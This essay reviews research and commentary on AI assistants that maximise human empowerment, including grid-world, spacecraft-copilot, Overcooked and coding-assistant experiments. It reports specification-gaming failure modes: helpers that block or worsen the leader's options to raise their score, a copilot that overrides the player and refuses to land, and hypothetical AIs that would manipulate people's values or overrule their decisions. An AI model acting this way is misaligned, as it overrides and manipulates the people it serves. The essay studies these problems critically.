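*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) tested helpers that didn't know the goal of the agent they were helping, called the leader. In one small grid, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper's reward was the number or variety of states the leader could reach within 1, 3 or 12 steps. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future learned to stand on the switch.

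In a second grid, the door was always open and the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. Some helpers with a short horizon stood at the entrance and kept the leader out. The leader had fewer choices inside the corridor, so keeping it out raised the helper's reward. Helpers with a long horizon stayed out of the way, probably because the leader could walk into the corridor and back out within 12 steps. A longer horizon wouldn't solve the problem if the leader could never come back out.

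The researchers also tried larger worlds, where they used the unpredictability of the leader's next move as a simpler measure of choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader better than helpers trained directly on its reward, perhaps because the measure of choice gave them feedback at every step, while the leader was rarely caught.

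These results are encouraging, but Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the helpers' rewards directly from the leader's decision-making program. A helper for real people would have to estimate how they make decisions by observing their behaviour. With the simpler measure, a helper could also raise its score by making the leader's best option worse. Suppose a leader has four moves, one of them clearly best, and takes that one 97% of the time, with the rest split equally. The entropy of its choice is only 0.24 bits. If the best move becomes as bad as the others, the leader chooses at random and the entropy rises to 2 bits.

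### Guessing a goal or widening the options

An AI could instead try to infer what someone wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's destination. One version estimated the destination from the person's movements. Another tried to increase the number of situations the person and the blocks could end up in. The researchers ran 100 trials with random destinations, and the step counts below leave out failed trials.

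| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% success, 4.35 steps | 100% success, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% success, 4.51 steps | 55% success, 3.30 steps |
| Treats every cell as a possible goal | 90% success, 4.35 steps | 50% success, 2.27 steps |
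| Increases empowerment | 100% success, 5.24 steps | 100% success, 4.80 steps |

An assistant that inferred the wrong goal sometimes put a block on the person's true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither did anything useful until the trial timed out at 1,000 steps. An assistant that increased empowerment would have moved the block.

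Empowerment is most useful when a wrong guess about the goal would have serious consequences. In the results for the centre of the grid, if each failure counts as 1,000 steps, goal inference takes an average of about 452 steps when the true goal is missing from the candidates. Empowerment is then faster on average if the chance of a missing goal is above about 0.5%. If each failure counts as only 100 steps, the chance has to be above about 5%.

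Du and colleagues also tested real people in a video game where players use thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could change the player's commands. It earned a reward for landing in the right place but couldn't see the flags, so it had to rely on the player's last 20 actions. In one condition, it also earned a small bonus for empowerment, which the researchers approximated by simulating ten random continuations and measuring how much the craft's final positions varied.

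Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. The copilot with the bonus learned to slow and steady the craft. Players rated it higher for control, but this difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked.

When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would end its ability to go almost anywhere else. Cannell replies that the game is too short to test his claim. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years to live after landing, an AI that looked far enough ahead would land safely. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't explain why the AI would land where the pilot wanted. A pilot might choose a dangerous crater for its unusual rocks, and an AI that maximized only her later options would choose the safe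 plain.

### From possible control to actual control

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) presents a method that works in more complicated settings. It uses *effective empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actual actions influence the future, rather than the most influence any actions could have. The assistant can learn to estimate this influence by observing which actions lead to which later states.

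Their main theorem connects this measure to what the person wants. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

average reward ≥ (*e* ÷ β) × √(effective empowerment).

Here *e* is about 2.718, and β measures how consistently the person chooses the better action. Higher effective empowerment raises the minimum average reward, but quadrupling it only doubles that minimum. The average is over many possible goals, which the theorem assumes are spread evenly over the possible states of the world. Real goals are not spread evenly, because people care a great deal about a few outcomes, such as a child's health, and not at all about most others. Someone with one fixed goal may also act very predictably, and her effective empowerment is then low even if she always gets what she wants.

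The researchers tested the method in the cooking game *Overcooked*, where an assistant helps a simulated person prepare dishes.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens. But an assistant that acted randomly did about as well as or better than the one that inferred rewards, so the comparison may be better evidence about that version of reward inference than about reward inference in general. In one kitchen, the empowering assistant ignored a nearly full pot and waited to help with the one the person was filling. This gave the person's actions more influence, though someone who wanted to eat soon might have preferred that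 the assistant finish the nearly full pot.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Programmers often accept a long block of code from an AI assistant, then have to fix the part where it misjudged what they wanted. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make. They took programs that people had already written and, from some point in each, used a language model to estimate the probability of each following piece of text. The assistant learned to write only as far as the combined probability stayed above a threshold.

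Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.30. The combined probability is 0.81 for the first three and 0.24 for all four. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to suggest the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the accepted characters. In tests on difficult problems, a simulated programmer succeeded on average nearly three times as often with this assistant as with one trained conventionally on examples.

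This is the best evidence so far that the idea can improve a practical tool. It is weaker evidence for Cannell's larger proposal, because Ellis and colleagues' training method rewards the assistant for reproducing predictable text and never measures what the programmer can do afterwards. Predictable choices can also be important. For example, if many programmers handled passwords in the same unsafe way, the assistant would learn to do it for them without asking.

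### Whose empowerment?

Helping one person can reduce another's control. Suppose an assistant moves a box out of a user's way. She can now reach 12 cells instead of 6, but the box traps a bystander who could previously reach 8. The user gains one bit of empowerment and the bystander loses three. An assistant that counts only the user's empowerment will still move the box. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) introduces grid worlds for measuring this effect. Each contains a user, a bystander and an assistant whose objective is to help the user, and the software tracks every agent's empowerment as the assistant learns.

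An objective that counts everyone needs a rule for combining their power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes one that gives less credit for power that is unequal or risky. One simple way to discourage inequality is to add the square roots of people's power. If an AI can give two people either 9 units and 1 unit or 4.5 units each, the unequal split has the larger total, 10 compared with 9. But the square roots add up to 4 for the unequal split and about 4.24 for the equal one, so an AI maximizing their sum would choose the equal split.

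In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove that certain desirable properties restrict which formulas can measure this total. Their AI would maximise the total only "softly", so it wouldn't pursue the highest score regardless of the consequences. Their objective can also take into account social norms and people's limited ability to plan. They cautiously suggest that such an objective may be safer than one that tries to maximise people's utility directly. People would still have to make the choices about fairness, though the mathematics makes those choices explicit. Myers and colleagues note that reversing the sign of an empowerment objective would produce an AI that reduces a chosen person's control, which a government could use against its opponents.

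### Spending options

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Cannell's essay, objects that an AI designed to make people powerful will oppose their using that power. Suppose a woman is considering spending $100 on dinner. At 5% interest, the money would grow to about $13,000 in a century. An AI that optimized only for her distant options would advise her to save it, and would give the same advice every year.

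Cannell agrees that an AI optimising purely for empowerment would always put long-term power ahead of short-term pleasure. He replies that much of what looks like consumption exchanges one kind of power for another. Dinner with friends turns money into social ties, and a submarine trip provides knowledge and a good story. This is often true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because almost any expense has some later benefit. An AI would also have to check whether the exchange was a good one, since the friendships might add less to a person's future options than the money would have. Cannell accepts that an expensive meal alone at home is an exception.

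### Changing the person

An AI might also find it easier to change people than to keep offering them options they'll use up. Whatever people originally wanted, the AI would have reason to make them want only power, which Steiner compares to rivers all reaching the same ocean.

Cannell answers that an AI seeking to empower a person has no reason to change her values, because power would help her achieve any of them. A very capable AI could also enrich her more effectively by creating wealth for her than by making her greedy. It would also have to preserve her identity, since it couldn't empower her if she no longer existed.

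The first answer works for a single moment, because empowerment measures what a person could do, regardless of what she wants. It fails when the AI adds up her empowerment over time. Breeding lowered the grid agent's empowerment by about 0.97 bits, so an AI that added up that empowerment over the next 100 steps would gain about 97 bits by persuading the agent never to breed. Preserving identity may not prevent such persuasion either, because people can change their minds about having children and remain the same people. The AI would need a separate rule about which ways of influencing someone are acceptable.

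### A box that scrambles actions

Another commenter imagines a box that encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Her slightest movement would have enormous effects, so her empowerment would be extremely high. But she couldn't choose any of the effects.

Suppose a person is using a machine with 1,024 buttons, each of which produces a different result. Her empowerment is 10 bits whether or not the buttons are labeled. Labels let her choose the result she wants, but without them a single press has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it.

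Cannell doesn't reply directly to this objection, but he discusses a related problem. Some sequence of characters you could type would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but you have no practical way to find it. He therefore suggests counting only the results an agent could realistically bring about, given its ability to plan. That would solve the problem of the buttons, since she can't plan around results she can't predict. The scrambling box should also score low on a measure of how well people can pursue many different goals, such as Heitzig and Potham's.

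The same commenter notes that people sometimes want less power even when they understand it perfectly. No sensible person would want to be able to destroy the sun with a typo, and someone might want to share power because she thinks it would corrupt her. Even a better measure of control would count these limits as losses.

### Commitments that people can't reverse

Some choices are valuable because they remove options, as when a borrower promises to repay a loan, a couple marry, or an environmental protester lets friends tie her to a tree. An AI with a long horizon might approve of the loan, because a borrower who can make binding promises can buy a house. It has no similar reason to approve of the protest unless it also values the forest or the protester's wish to save it.

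JenniferRM, another commenter, asks what an empowering AI would do if someone decided after a very long life that she wanted to die. Cannell says it would try to stop her, and that it should. He imagines a happy man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour and would have wanted others to protect him. That is a good argument for treating the tumour and for helping people in despair. But as another commenter points out, it doesn't settle every case, because several countries allow euthanasia and many people think it is sometimes right. An AI that gave no weight to such a decision would impose its own answer to a moral question.

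Cannell also expects an empowering AI to give people power over the AI itself, which would be a valuable safeguard. But if people order the AI to let them give up some of their options, obeying lowers the score it is designed to raise. JenniferRM argues that people who had to bargain with the AI for permission would already have lost control.

### What empowerment would miss

Natural selection had to supply separate drives for breeding and for making sacrifices for relatives, which suggests where to look for the human values that empowerment would miss. An AI built to empower people would have no equivalents of these drives unless developers added them.

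Having children can conflict with empowerment, for people as well as animals. Myers and colleagues note that a family with a new baby has fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. Cannell says an AI that empowered only a fixed group of people might try to end reproduction, and that even one with broader concerns might want people to move their minds onto computers and reduce the biological population. He thinks a broader definition of whom to empower would weaken the motive to end reproduction. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the AI should count people who don't exist yet, and how much.

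The gap probably extends to anything people value as a use of their time or power rather than as a way to gain more of either. Examples include caring for a dying parent, keeping a promise to someone who will never know, giving money anonymously and spending an afternoon listening to music. Each may bring some later benefit, but people don't value it for that reason, and an AI that counted only the benefit would recommend doing less of it.

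Cannell considers these differences small. He thinks the values that depart from empowerment mostly concern sex and reproduction and are also the most likely to change as people do, so trying to preserve them permanently could be a disaster. One commenter replies that these values determine what the future contains. Two civilisations could have equal power, with one using it for art and friendship and the other for making paperclips, and measuring their power wouldn't show which is better.

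### Empowerment later, preferences now

Cannell answers many of these objections by proposing that an AI use learned human preferences for short-term decisions, such as whether to buy an expensive meal, and empowerment for long-term ones, where he expects most goals to require the same preparations. He argues that predictions of people's values become less reliable with time. If each value an AI has learned has a 2% chance of changing each year, only about 36% will be unchanged after 50 years. Empowerment would allow for these changes by keeping people's options open.

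This is a sensible reason to preserve options, but dividing by time doesn't separate preparing for a goal from achieving it. A woman may want a forest to remain untouched for a thousand years, which means she wants nobody to have the option of cutting it down, even in the distant future. Parents who decide to have a child are also making a decision about someone who may live for 80 years. An AI that used their preferences for the first few years and empowerment after that might help them have the child, or it might decide that the later loss of options outweighed their wish, depending on where the developers put the boundary.

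A more promising division depends on what the AI knows and whether people have made a decision. When the AI is uncertain about someone's goal, it could avoid closing off their options, an approach that Du and colleagues' results support. Once the person makes a clear and informed choice, the AI could help them carry it out, even if the result is permanent. Another commenter suggests a related rule, that the AI offer help but never act without permission. Under either rule, the AI would need to judge whether a choice was informed and whether it harmed anyone else, so developers would still have to do the difficult work of learning and representing human values. But an AI that understood those values poorly would have less chance to do irreversible harm.

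Developers could test this approach by giving people goals that reduce their options, then checking whether the AI helps, stalls or tries to change their minds. Most of the experiments so far used goals such as reaching a cell, cooking a meal or finishing a program, which rarely require people to give up many options. Landing the spacecraft did require this, and the copilot would not land when empowerment was weighted too heavily.
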